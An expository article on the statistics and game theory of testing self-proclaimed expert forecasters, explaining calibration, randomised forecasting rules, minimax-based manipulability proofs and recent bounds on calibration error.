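# Can a test tell whether a self-proclaimed expert forecaster knows anything?

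## The problem of testing a forecaster

Expert testing is a field on the border of statistics and game theory. Its researchers ask whether someone who doesn't know the probabilities of future events can check a forecaster's claim to know them against what later happens. Such claims are common. Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, list forecasts of weather, inflation, epidemics, earthquakes, financial risk and elections.

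Statisticians usually check forecasts as though the forecaster had reported them honestly. The meteorologist Glenn Brier worried in 1950 that a forecaster who expects a test may misreport to pass it, and since the late 1990s economists and statisticians have studied what a forecaster can achieve this way. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls the subject "strategic hypothesis testing" and traces it to results showing that someone who knows nothing about the events can pass a test designed to accept forecasters who have the right probabilities, as long as they know how the test works.

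A single probability forecast is hard to prove wrong. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) opens with the question of whether a forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain was wrong if it rains. One rainy day cannot settle this, because a forecaster with the right probabilities would see rain after a quarter of such forecasts. Data can flatly contradict a theory only if the theory gives some outcome probability zero. Otherwise, as *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) explains, the tester has to gather a lot of data and reject the theory if something happens that the theory makes very unlikely. But a low probability alone is not enough reason to reject a theory. Every particular sequence of ten tosses of a fair coin has probability 1/1,024, so some very unlikely sequence must occur even when the coin is fair. The tester must therefore decide beforehand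 which unlikely sequences will count against the theory.

### Alice, Bob and the test

The standard model has a tester, Alice, and a forecaster, Bob. Each day has an outcome, 0 or 1 (dry or wet, say). Alice announces her test. Bob studies it and then announces his theory, before any outcome has occurred. The outcomes then occur, and the test returns a verdict. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya 2008) uses a variant in which Bob still knows the test in advance, but each day he announces only a probability for that day's outcome and keeps the rest of his theory to himself.

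A *theory* is a complete rule. For every possible history of outcomes h, including the empty history before day one, it gives a number f(h) between 0 and 1, the probability that the next outcome is 1. Suppose Bob's theory puts the chance of rain at 0.5 on the first day, at 0.8 on the second day if the first was wet, and at 0.3 if the first was dry. Then the sequence "wet, dry" has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Multiplying in this way gives every finite sequence a probability:

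P(s₁, …, sₙ) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where qₜ is f(s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) if the outcome sₜ is 1, and one minus that number if sₜ is 0. So a theory amounts to a probability law P over infinite sequences of outcomes, and the letter P can stand for both.

A *forecast* is much less than a theory. It is the single probability that Bob gives for the next outcome after what has in fact happened:

pₜ = f(s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) = P(s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, 1) / P(s₁, …, sₜ₋₁).

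If the first day in the example is wet, Bob's second forecast is 0.8. The 0.3 is also part of his theory, but he never announces it.

A *test* is a function T that takes a sequence s and a theory P and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Alice would like it to separate two kinds of Bob: the true expert, who knows the law behind the outcomes and reports it, and the ignorant forecaster, who knows nothing of that law but wants to pass. Her first demand protects the expert. A test *passes the truth* with probability 1 − ε if

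P{s : T(s, P) = 1} ≥ 1 − ε for every law P.

If Bob announces the law that generates the data, he fails the test with probability at most ε, say 5%, whatever that law is. Statisticians call this controlling the type I error, the rejection of a true hypothesis.

The phrase "for every law" makes this a strong demand. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give two reasons why Alice doesn't start by assuming something about the data, for instance that each day's outcome is an independent toss of the same coin. First, it is very hard to show that a quantity like inflation or GDP follows any of the well-behaved processes in textbooks. Second, if Alice knew that the outcomes were tosses of one coin, she could estimate the coin's bias from the data and would not need Bob. She wants an expert because she doesn't know which law generates the data, and a test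 that ruled out some theories in advance might rule out the true one.

A test that must pass a forecaster who knows the truth ends up passing nearly everyone, and Foster and Vohra use a one-day test to explain why. Suppose the test may reject a true theory with probability at most ε = 0.05. If Bob forecasts 0.5, each outcome has probability 0.5 under his theory, so Alice may not reject him after either one. Bob can fail only if his forecast is at least 0.95 or at most 0.05.

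Alice has more ways to reject a theory when the test lasts ten days. If Bob's theory is that the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, she can put up to 51 of the 1,024 possible sequences in its rejection set, and she can find some sequences to reject for any other theory too. Bob can therefore fail if he commits to one theory, but he can instead choose his theory at random. Suppose he finds twenty theories whose rejection sets do not overlap and picks one with equal probability. Any sequence that occurs is in the rejection set of at most one of the twenty, so Bob passes with probability at least 95% whatever the outcomes.

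That is the idea behind the central definition. Write ζ (zeta) for a lottery over theories. A test is *manipulable* with probability 1 − ε if there is a ζ such that

ζ{P : T(s, P) = 1} ≥ 1 − ε for every sequence s.

Bob can randomise so that he will probably pass no matter what happens, and he needs to know only the test to do this. Alice then has little reason to run the test if Bob knows it, because she can predict the verdict before seeing any data.

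### Which predictions the test may use

Tests also differ in how much of a theory they use. A *prequential* test uses only the outcomes and the forecasts that Bob's theory gave along the way. If the first day is wet, for example, the result does not depend on what Bob would have forecast after a dry one. Formally, if two theories P and P′ give the same forecasts all along the sequence s, then T(s, P) = T(s, P′). Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, trace this restriction to the statistician Philip Dawid, who argued in 1984 that the assessment of a theory should depend only on its forecasts along the observed data.

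Under a *future-independent* test, Alice can reject a theory on a given day only on the basis of the outcomes so far and the theory's predictions for dates up to that day. Formally, if f and f′ agree on every history shorter than m days, and the test rejects f after the outcomes s₁, …, sₘ, then it must also reject f′ after those outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni illustrate what this excludes with the prediction "If it rains tomorrow, then it will also rain the day after tomorrow." A future-dependent test could reject Bob's theory today because it makes this prediction, even though Alice has no data yet on either day.

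Shmaya points out that neither restriction implies the other. Unlike a prequential test, a future-independent test may use predictions for histories that did not occur, as long as they concern dates up to the rejection. But its rejections always come at a finite date, whereas a prequential verdict may depend on the whole infinite record. If Bob gives only daily forecasts, Alice has no other predictions to use, so any rejection she makes at a finite date meets both restrictions.

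### Risk, uncertainty and the worst case

The definitions of passing the truth and of manipulability are similar, but they differ in what is random. Passing the truth is defined for a fixed theory, with outcomes that vary according to the law that governs them. When Bob manipulates a test, the randomness comes from his own choice of theory, and the sequence of outcomes is fixed. Alice can also choose her test at random.

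Economists speak of risk when the odds are known and of uncertainty when the evidence is too poor to give any odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's standard example, many people would rather draw from an urn in which half the balls win than from an urn whose contents they don't know. An ignorant Bob faces both risk and uncertainty. He knows the odds of his own lottery because he built it, and he knows the odds of Alice's test if he knows how she draws it. But he knows nothing about the outcomes, so it would make no sense to assign him an expected chance of passing that averages over them.

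The literature therefore judges his prospects by the worst sequence that could occur. This follows the maxmin rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989: compute the expected payoff under each possibility, and value the plan by the lowest figure. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, attach a payoff to it. Bob receives a reward worth u for delivering a theory and suffers a penalty worth d if Alice rejects it, so that his lottery ζ is worth

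u − d × (the highest probability of rejection over all sequences s).

Suppose the reward is 1, the penalty is 10, and an ignorant Bob can manipulate the test with probability 95%. His expected payoff is at least 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so he takes part. If every lottery he could devise failed with near certainty on some sequence, his worst-case expected payoff would be about 1 − 10 = −9, and he would stay away.

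Few real forecasters are this pessimistic. The assumption is meant to make Bob's task as hard as possible, since a plan that satisfies someone who expects the worst will also satisfy someone more hopeful. It also doesn't matter whether the true process is random. If a lottery passes with probability at least 95% on each sequence, it passes with probability at least 95% under any law, because its chance of passing under a law is an average of its chances on individual sequences.

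Keeping the test secret helps Alice little if Bob can anticipate the odds with which she picks each test. Foster and Vohra note that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a mixture of known ones, and that a mixture of tests that pass the truth also passes the truth. If Bob has no idea of the odds, he loses this protection. In their paper on future-independent tests, Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single lottery gives him a positive guaranteed chance against all such tests, even when they are limited to those that accept a true expert at least half the time.

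### An easy test and how to pass it

The same paper contains a small example in which Bob needs no lottery at all. Alice compares Bob's average forecast with the overall frequency of 1. After n days the running error is

Rₙ = (1/n) × [(p₁ − s₁) + … + (pₙ − sₙ)],

and she rejects Bob if, on any day from some starting date onwards, this error is at least as large as a tolerance η in either direction. With a late enough starting date the test passes the truth. For a tolerance of 0.05, a standard inequality for sums of this kind (Azuma and Hoeffding's) shows that a start on day 1,800 keeps a true expert's chance of ever failing below 5%, whatever the law.

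Bob forecasts 1 when the running error is below zero, 0 when it is above zero, and 0.5 when it is exactly zero, as it is at the start. Here are ten days of his forecasts, with arbitrarily chosen outcomes.

| Day | Bob's forecast | Outcome | Sum of errors so far | Running error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.167 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
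| 5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.100 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.083 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.071 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.063 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.056 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.050 |

The fourth column is always −0.5 or +0.5, whatever the outcomes. When the sum is −0.5, Bob forecasts 1, so the day's error is either 0 or +1 and the sum ends at −0.5 or +0.5. When the sum is +0.5, he forecasts 0, so the error is either 0 or −1 and the sum again ends at one of those two values. The size of the running error after n days is therefore exactly 1/(2n), which is about 0.0003 by day 1,800. A true expert forecasting a fair coin would say 0.5 every day and would typically be off by about 0.012 by then, so on this measure Bob, who knows nothing, looks about forty times better than the expert.

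Bob's forecasts are still worthless. On days 3, 4, 6 and 8 he declared an outcome certain and the opposite happened. Alice could also fail anyone whose theory gave probability zero to what occurred, but Bob could then say 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0. His running error would settle within about 0.01 of zero, well inside her tolerance.

A better repair is to sort the days by forecast, as the calibration test does by checking the frequency of 1 separately for each forecast probability. In the table, the outcome was 1 on four of the six days when Bob had called it certain and on two of the three days when he had called it impossible, which is two thirds in both cases. This rule would fail the calibration test if the pattern continued. Would Bob also fail if he had studied the test before he began, and if not, is there a harder test that he would fail?

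## How a forecaster with no knowledge can be calibrated

Dawid set out the calibration test in 1982, using weather forecasts as his example. A forecaster is calibrated, and passes the test, if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability they forecast.

Alice needs a number to go with this. Suppose Bob picks his forecasts from a finite list, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After T days, let n(x) be the number of days on which he forecast x, and r(x) the number of those days on which the outcome was 1. His calibration score is

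K = Σₓ (n(x)/T) × |r(x)/n(x) − x|,

which is his average miss, with each forecast weighted by how often he used it. Alice accepts Bob if the score is below some small tolerance after a large number of days. The ten-day table above gives 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.45, which is terrible.

Real forecasters can do badly on this test too. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied the ten-year forecasts of political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

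A true expert passes because his errors cannot build up in one direction. On every day when he says 0.3, the chance of rain given everything so far is 0.3, so the difference between outcome and forecast averages zero. This holds even if each day's weather depends on the weather before it. After 10,000 such days, the standard deviation of the summed differences is √(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 46 days, so the frequency of rain will typically be within half a percentage point of 30%. If the expert's probabilities fall between the values on the list, he rounds them, which adds at most half a step to his score. Dawid proved that an expert passes in the long run with probability one, whatever probability law governs the weather. Pomatto points out that Alice needs no theory of the weather to run the test.

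Calibration also helps people who use forecasts. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, imagine a traveller who hears the rain forecast in an unfamiliar city. If she knows the forecasts are calibrated, she can apply her own rule, such as taking an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%, without first studying the local forecaster's habits.

### Why Bob has to randomise

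Suppose Bob follows a fixed rule that gives exactly one forecast after every history. An opponent who knows the rule, called Nature in the literature, can work out each forecast in advance and choose the outcome 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The frequency of 1s is then 1 for every forecast value below 0.5 and 0 for every other value. Each value Bob uses misses its frequency by at least 0.5, so his score never falls below 0.5. Oakes and Dawid published arguments of this kind in 1985.

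Sensible rules fail in this way too. Suppose Bob forecasts 0.5 on the first day and, on each later day, the fraction of past outcomes that were 1. Nature's recipe gives a 0 on the first day, so Bob forecasts 0 on the second and a 1 occurs. The fraction is then 0.5, so the next outcome is 0, and the outcomes keep alternating. Bob forecasts 0.5 before every 0, and 0, 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and so on before the 1s. This can happen without an adversary, since alternation is an ordinary pattern that could occur by itself.

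Nature's recipe works only if the outcome can depend on the forecast Bob makes that day. If Bob draws his forecast at random, Nature may know his odds and all his earlier forecasts, but must settle the outcome without knowing that day's draw. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises in this way can bring his forecasts and the observed frequencies as close together as he likes on any sequence of outcomes. In their later restatement, there is a randomised rule such that, for every ε > 0 and every sequence, the probability that the calibration score is below ε is eventually above 1 − ε.

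### A rule that works

The two had a rule and a proof by 1991, but the proof was very long. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gave a short one for an almost identical rule. He divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and forecasts only their midpoints. A midpoint counts as correct so far if, over the times it was forecast, the event happened with a frequency inside its interval. If some midpoint is correct, Bob forecasts it. Otherwise, some midpoint that has been too low must sit just below one that has been too high, and Bob picks one of the two at random, which Foster says "only hides the last digit of the forecast."

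Foster and Hart found an even simpler version, which uses the points of a grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. For each forecast x, Bob keeps track of the gap

G(x) = r(x) − x × n(x),

the number of 1s on the days when he forecast x, minus the number there should have been. A positive gap means that x has been too low. Each day he does one of two things:

1. If some forecast has a gap of exactly zero, he makes that forecast.
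2. If not, he finds two neighbouring forecasts, c₁ and the next one up, c₂, such that G(c₁) is positive and G(c₂) is negative. He then picks c₁ with probability |G(c₂)| / (|G(c₁)| + |G(c₂)|) and c₂ otherwise.

Such a pair always exists when no gap is zero. A forecast of 0 can only have been too low and a forecast of 1 can only have been too high, so the gap is positive at 0, negative at 1, and must change sign somewhere on the grid between them.

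For example, let Bob's possible forecasts be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A forecast he has never used has a gap of zero, so he spends the first days trying the forecasts out. Suppose that after 100 days he has used all eleven and none has a zero gap. He has forecast 0.4 on ten days, 0.5 on thirteen and 0.6 on ten, and five days in each group were wet. The gaps are 5 − 4 = +1 for 0.4, 5 − 6.5 = −1.5 for 0.5, and 5 − 6 = −1 for 0.6. The forecasts below 0.4 all have positive gaps, and those above 0.6 all have negative gaps. The draws and outcomes below are arbitrary.

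| Day | Gaps that matter | Bob's odds | Draw | Outcome | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.4: +1.0; 0.5: −1.5 | 0.4 (60%), 0.5 (40%) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4: +0.6 |
| 102 | 0.4: +0.6; 0.5: −1.5 | 0.4 (71%), 0.5 (29%) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5: −1.0 |
| 103 | 0.4: +0.6; 0.5: −1.0 | 0.4 (62.5%), 0.5 (37.5%) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5: −0.5 |
| 104 | 0.4: +0.6; 0.5: −0.5 | 0.4 (45%), 0.5 (55%) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5: 0 |
| 105 | 0.5: 0 | 0.5 (100%) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5: +0.5 |
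| 106 | 0.5: +0.5; 0.6: −1.0 | 0.5 (67%), 0.6 (33%) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6: −0.6 |

After five wet days in a row, Bob's forecasts have risen from around 0.4 to around 0.6. He has no idea why it is raining and is raising them only to bring his record back into calibration.

To see why the repair works, add up the squares of all the gaps and call the total S. If Bob forecasts c and the outcome is a (0 or 1), only the gap at c changes, and S changes by

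2 × G(c) × (a − c) + (a − c)².

The second term is never more than 1. If the first term were never positive, S would be at most T after T days, so no gap could be larger than √T, and every gap would become negligible relative to the number of days as T grew. Bob therefore wants the first term to be zero or less whether or not it rains, and the odds in the table come close to achieving this. On day 101, the first term would add an average of 2 × (0.6 × 1.0 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.5 × 0.5) = 0.12 to S if it rained, and 2 × (−0.6 × 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.5 × 0.5) = 0.12 if it stayed dry. If he had been certain to forecast 0.4, rain would have added 1.2.

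The remaining 0.12 arises because the two forecasts are a tenth apart, and it shrinks as the grid gets finer. Foster and Hart show that this rule's long-run calibration score is on the order of 1/√N. If Bob uses the average error G(x)/n(x) in place of the gap, his long-run score is at most 1/(2N), or 0.05 on a grid of tenths. No rule restricted to that grid can guarantee less, since it might rain each day independently with probability 0.45, and every forecast on the grid is at least 0.05 away from 0.45.

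Foster's proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956 about repeated games in which each round's payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number. The theorem describes when a player can force the average list towards a target set. If the set is convex, he can do so if, whenever the average is outside the set, he can randomise so that the next payoff is expected to pull the average back towards it. In the calibration game, the list contains the amounts by which each forecast has been too high or too low, and the target is the set of lists with no positive entry. Pomatto works through the case with only two forecasts, 1/4 and 3/4, where the expected squared distance from the target after T days is at most a constant divided by T. *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2009) uses the same theorem to cover any finite number of outcomes, such as sun, rain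 and snow.

Foster and Hart suggest calling what this rule does "backcasting" rather than forecasting, because it involves no prediction of tomorrow's weather. They also think the rule should make people less surprised that election forecasters and the "superforecasters" of Tetlock's later research are so well calibrated. They claim only that calibration is easy to get on yes-or-no questions, not that these forecasters hedge on purpose. That is a fair warning about calibration plots, but it isn't evidence against the forecasters, whose records people also judge by accuracy.

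### A proof without a rule

In 1995 Sergiu Hart found a much shorter proof that a calibrated rule exists. He treated the whole test as one game with a fixed number of days T and a fixed grid of k + 1 forecasts. Nature chooses one of the 2^T possible sequences, and Bob chooses a complete plan that assigns a grid forecast to every history he might face. Bob's loss is his calibration score. Both players have finitely many options, although Bob has a great many. With eleven forecasts and three days, there are seven possible histories and 11⁷, or about 19 million, plans.

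Suppose Nature chooses first, by a lottery over sequences, and Bob learns the odds of the lottery but not the result. He can then calculate the probability of a 1 on each day given the outcomes so far, round it to the grid and announce it. Because he knows the true odds, his expected score is small if the test is long enough for the grid. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that Bob does not need to learn the odds in a finite game like this one. If he can keep his expected score below some level against every lottery whose odds he is told, then he can choose among plans by a single lottery of his own that keeps it below that level against every sequence.

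The proof uses very little about calibration. It requires that someone who knows the odds does well on the test, which is also true of many other tests. But Bob can't use the proof to make his forecasts, because finding the lottery directly would mean solving an impossibly large game.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine found a way between the two approaches in 1999. In *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, Zhang (2026) describes their procedure as a myopic minimax construction, meaning that it applies the theorem one day at a time. Each day is a small game in which Bob picks a forecast, Nature picks 0 or 1, and Bob's loss is the amount by which his record worsens. If he knew that day's chance of rain, he could forecast the nearest grid point and worsen his record only slightly on average. By the minimax theorem, he can do equally well without knowing the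 chance by choosing his forecast at random with suitable odds. Foster and Hart's two-neighbour rule can be read as an explicit solution of a daily game like this one.

### How fast the error falls

A test of finite length might still catch Bob if his score fell too slowly. Researchers measure this with the total error, which is T times the score:

E = Σₓ |r(x) − x × n(x)|.

Against the alternating sequence above, the deterministic Bob has a total error of more than T/2. Foster and Vohra's method reduces this to the order of T^(2/3). Zhang explains the exponent as a balance between two sources of error. With m forecasts on the grid, rounding adds an error of up to about T/m, and chance deviations across the m forecasts add about √(mT). A finer grid reduces the rounding error but increases the error from chance. The two are equal when m is about T^(1/3), which makes each about T^(2/3). Over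 a million days, ignoring constant factors, this gives a grid of about 100 forecasts and a total error of about 10,000, or 0.01 per day.

For two decades the best lower bound on calibration error was √T, which comes from tossing a fair coin. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) shows that a forecaster can achieve √T, apart from logarithmic factors, when the outcomes are independent draws with one fixed probability, even if he doesn't know that probability. Qiao and Valiant proved in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020) that he can't do this against arbitrary sequences, for which they raised the lower bound to the order of T^0.528.

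They did it by reducing calibration to a game with plus and minus signs on a row of cells. Each cell stands for a range of probabilities, and a sign in it stands for an error in Bob's past forecasts in that range. A plus at 0.6 means that it rained on more than 60% of the days when he said 0.6. If the chance of rain today is only 0.3, he can say 0.6 again and expect to cancel some of that error. In the game, one player points to an empty cell. The other has to put a sign in it, but may first erase minuses to its left and pluses to its right. The first player wants many signs left at the end, and the second wants few.

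Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (*Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, 2024) let players reuse cells once they are empty, and showed that good strategies for erasing signs in this version translate into good forecasting rules. They found a strategy that brings the total error below T^(2/3) for the first time, to T^(2/3 − η) for some positive η that they did not calculate. They also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, which holds even if Nature must draw the whole sequence before the first forecast.

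Their upper bound, like Hart's proof, showed that a rule exists without giving an efficient way to run it. Zhang supplied one in July 2026, with a running time of about T^3.5, which is polynomial but still means more than 10²¹ steps for a million days. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit value for the improved exponent, 0.662942288, which is only slightly below two thirds. For a million days, again ignoring constants, this lowers the upper bound from 10,000 to about 9,500. The lower bound is about 1,800, and nobody knows where between the two the true value lies.

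The exact exponent matters less to Alice than it may seem, because the slow rate is a property of calibration and Bob's ignorance doesn't make it any worse. By the minimax theorem, the smallest expected error Bob can guarantee equals the smallest expected error that a forecaster who knew the law could achieve under the hardest law. So if Alice sets a tolerance too tight for Bob to expect to meet, there is some law under which an expert can't expect to meet it either.

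If Alice fixes a tolerance ε in advance and measures only how far the score exceeds it, the excess can shrink faster, at a rate of 1/√T per day. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that this is the best possible rate in general.

### Smooth calibration needs no lottery

The alternating sequence shows that the calibration score can heavily penalize tiny differences between forecasts. By day 100, Bob's forecasts before a 1 have reached 49/99, or about 0.495, and his forecasts before a 0 are 0.5. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would treat these forecasts the same, and it rains on half the days. But the score puts 0.495 and 0.5 in separate bins, one containing only 1s and the other only 0s, so the miss in each is as large as possible. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, give a simpler case.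 If half the outcomes are 1, a constant forecast of 0.5 has no error, but adding a different tiny amount to each forecast puts every day in its own bin and raises the total error to the order of T.

*Smooth calibration* repairs this by treating nearby forecasts alike. Take any function f that assigns each forecast a weight between −1 and 1, and whose values at two forecasts never differ by more than the forecasts themselves do. The smooth calibration error is the largest value that the weighted sum

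f(p₁)(s₁ − p₁) + … + f(p_T)(s_T − p_T)

can take for any such f, where pₜ is the forecast and sₜ the outcome on day t. If it rains too often when the forecast is anywhere near 0.3, a function with a small bump around 0.3 will pick this up. But no function can give 0.495 and 0.5 very different weights. On the alternating sequence, the rule of forecasting the past frequency has an ordinary total error of more than 500,000 after a million days. Its smooth error is less than 6. (Other sequences would defeat that rule under either measure, for instance a long run of 0s followed by an equally long run of 1s.)

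Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, showed that Bob can guarantee smooth calibration on every sequence without randomising. Their 2021 paper has a simple proof. Blending the gaps of nearby forecasts makes the gap a continuous function of the forecast. If the gap is zero or negative at 0, Bob forecasts 0, and if it is zero or positive at 1, he forecasts 1. Otherwise it is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it is zero somewhere in between, and he forecasts that point. On a grid, the gap could jump from positive to negative without passing through zero, which is why he had to choose randomly between two neighbouring forecasts.

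The guarantee for a forecaster who doesn't randomise holds even if everyone learns the forecast before the outcome is settled. Foster and Hart call such forecasts "leaky". Ordinary calibration has no such guarantee, because an opponent who sees the randomly drawn forecast can use the 1985 recipe. This matters when people react to forecasts, as when a published forecast of a bank run affects whether depositors withdraw their money.

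Smooth errors also fall faster. Qiao and Zheng showed in 2024 that the best guaranteed smooth error is between the orders of T^(1/3) and √T, and Ji and Gu proved that it is of the order of √T. Their proof uses an opponent who tilts the odds as Bob's errors accumulate, so that shading his forecasts to make up for past errors adds more to his error. Against a fair coin, Bob could keep the smooth error tiny by shading his forecasts slightly. Ji and Gu also report an explicit deterministic rule, published by Arunachaleswaran and co-authors in 2025, whose forecasts on any sequence of T days could be made perfectly calibrated by changes that add up to no more than 2√T + 1. Over a million days, that is 2,001, or about 0.002 per day.

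### Checking rules

Smoothing makes the test more lenient. Alice could also try making it stricter, because forecasts can be calibrated and still miss obvious patterns. Foster and Vohra give the example of a forecaster who says 0.5 every day while the outcomes repeat 0, 0, 1, 1 forever. He is calibrated overall, and on the odd and even days separately. But he says 0.5 even after two 0s, when the next outcome is always a 1.

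A *checking rule* determines from the outcomes so far whether to mark the coming day. One rule might mark every day that follows two 0s, and another every day whose number is prime. Alice then compares forecasts with frequencies on the marked days only. She can also combine a rule with a range of forecasts, for example to mark only the even days on which Bob's forecast is below 0.5.

The two-neighbour method still works here if Bob keeps a separate set of gaps for each rule, containing only the days that the rule marked. Each morning he sees which rules mark the coming day, adds their gaps together at each forecast, and applies the method to the sums. The sum cannot be negative at forecast 0 or positive at forecast 1, so it must still be zero at some forecast or change sign between two neighbouring ones. With a fine enough grid, he can satisfy any finite list of rules.

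Bob can also pass an infinite list of checking rules. Ehud Lehrer proved in 2001 that a forecaster can pass any countable list of rules that depend on outcomes (countable means that the rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra extended this in 2003 to rules that also depend on the forecasts. There are only countably many computer programs, so one such list contains every checking rule that a computer could carry out, and Bob can pass them all at once on every sequence of outcomes.

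This Bob's forecasts are no longer worthless, at least on simple sequences. To pass the rule about two 0s in the example, he has to bring his forecasts on those days close to 1, so he has in effect learned the pattern. But he still starts with no knowledge, and his forecasts are still worthless when the outcomes follow no pattern that his rules detect. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, and Alice may wait a very long time before a particular rule has marked enough days to matter.

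Machine learning researchers study a closely related test called *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups of cases at once. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) reports that known methods achieve a total error of about T^(2/3) multiplied by the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. Bob can therefore handle a very long list of groups, since going from a thousand to a million multiplies his error bound by only about 1.4.

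Foster and Vohra argue that a test with uncountably many checking rules could tell Bob from an expert. If a forecaster satisfied every possible rule, his predictions would agree with the future as well as the past, a property called merging. But Alice sees only one sequence, and on a single sequence even an expert would fail this test. Suppose the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin and the expert says 0.5 each day. Whichever sequence occurs, some rule marks exactly the days on which a 1 came up. He said 0.5 on those days and the outcome was always 1, so he is certain to fail at least one rule. With a countable list of rules, he passes them all with probability one, because he fails each rule with probability zero, and countably many events of probability zero still have probability zero when taken together.

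## Why tests that accept every true expert can also be passed by ignorant ones

Bob can pass many tests other than calibration, even if he knows nothing. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved this for any test, however clever, that turns a record of forecasts and outcomes into a pass or a fail by a fixed deadline and reliably accepts true experts. If a true expert passes with probability at least 95%, whatever the true law is, then Bob can also pass with probability at least 95%, whatever the outcomes are.

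### A test with 100 outcomes

Suppose there is only one day, and one of 100 numbered balls will come out of an urn. Bob's theory gives each ball a probability. Alice picks the least likely ball under his theory, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie, and rejects him if that ball comes out.

The least likely of 100 balls has a probability of at most 1%, because otherwise the total would exceed 100%. A true expert therefore passes with probability at least 99%. The test also seems able to catch Bob, because every theory he could announce would fail if a certain ball were drawn.

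But Bob can pick a number from 1 to 100 at random, give the ball with that number probability zero, and give each of the others 1/99. He fails only if the ball that comes out is the one he picked. Whichever ball comes out, the chance that he picked it is 1%, so he passes with probability 99% without knowing anything about the urn. If Alice objects to the zero, he can give his chosen ball 0.9% and each of the others about 1.001%, and his chance of passing stays the same.

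Bob has to fit his lottery to the test. Suppose Alice rejects more balls, starting with the least likely and continuing as long as their total probability stays within 5%. If Bob gives five random balls probability zero and the other 95 equal shares, Alice can reject those five and four more. The other balls are all tied, so she rejects the ones with the lowest numbers, and Bob is certain to fail if ball 1 comes out. He does better to give his five random balls 0.99% each and the others slightly more than 1%. The five then add up to 4.95%, so Alice can't reject a sixth, and Bob passes with probability 95% whichever ball comes out.

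Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, uses the same trick against a test that lasts many days. Alice chooses a benchmark law and passes Bob if his theory gave the observed history a higher probability than the benchmark did. Bob picks one possible history at random, gives it probability zero, and raises all the others in proportion. If the benchmark is a fair coin and the test lasts ten days, every other history goes from 1/1,024 to 1/1,023. Bob fails only if he picked the history that occurs, so he passes 99.9% of the time. The test also fails some true experts, since one who correctly says that the coin is fair ties with the benchmark and never passes.

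### The proof as a game

In each of these examples, someone had to spot the trick, but Sandroni's proof shows that there always is one. It uses the same method as Hart's proof for calibration and applies to any test that lasts n days and passes the truth with probability 1 − ε. As in Hart's game, Nature chooses a sequence of outcomes, but Bob chooses a theory. He scores 1 if the test accepts it and 0 if it doesn't, and Nature aims to minimize his score.

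1. Suppose Nature uses a lottery, and Bob learns its odds but not its result. A lottery over sequences is a probability law over sequences, so it is also a theory that Bob can announce.
2. Bob announces it. The outcomes now come from the very law he announced, which makes him a true expert, and the test accepts him with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. Bob therefore has a good reply to every lottery whose odds he knows. By the minimax theorem, he also has a single lottery ζ of his own that wins with probability at least 1 − ε against anything Nature does.
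4. Nature could simply pick one sequence s. So ζ passes on s with probability at least 1 − ε, and since this holds for every s, the test is manipulable.

In symbols,

max over ζ of min over s of ζ{P : T(s, P) = 1} = min over Q of max over P of Q{s : T(s, P) = 1} ≥ 1 − ε.

The left side is the chance of passing that Bob can guarantee when he knows nothing. The middle is the chance he can guarantee when he knows Nature's lottery Q. The inequality holds because he can always announce Q.

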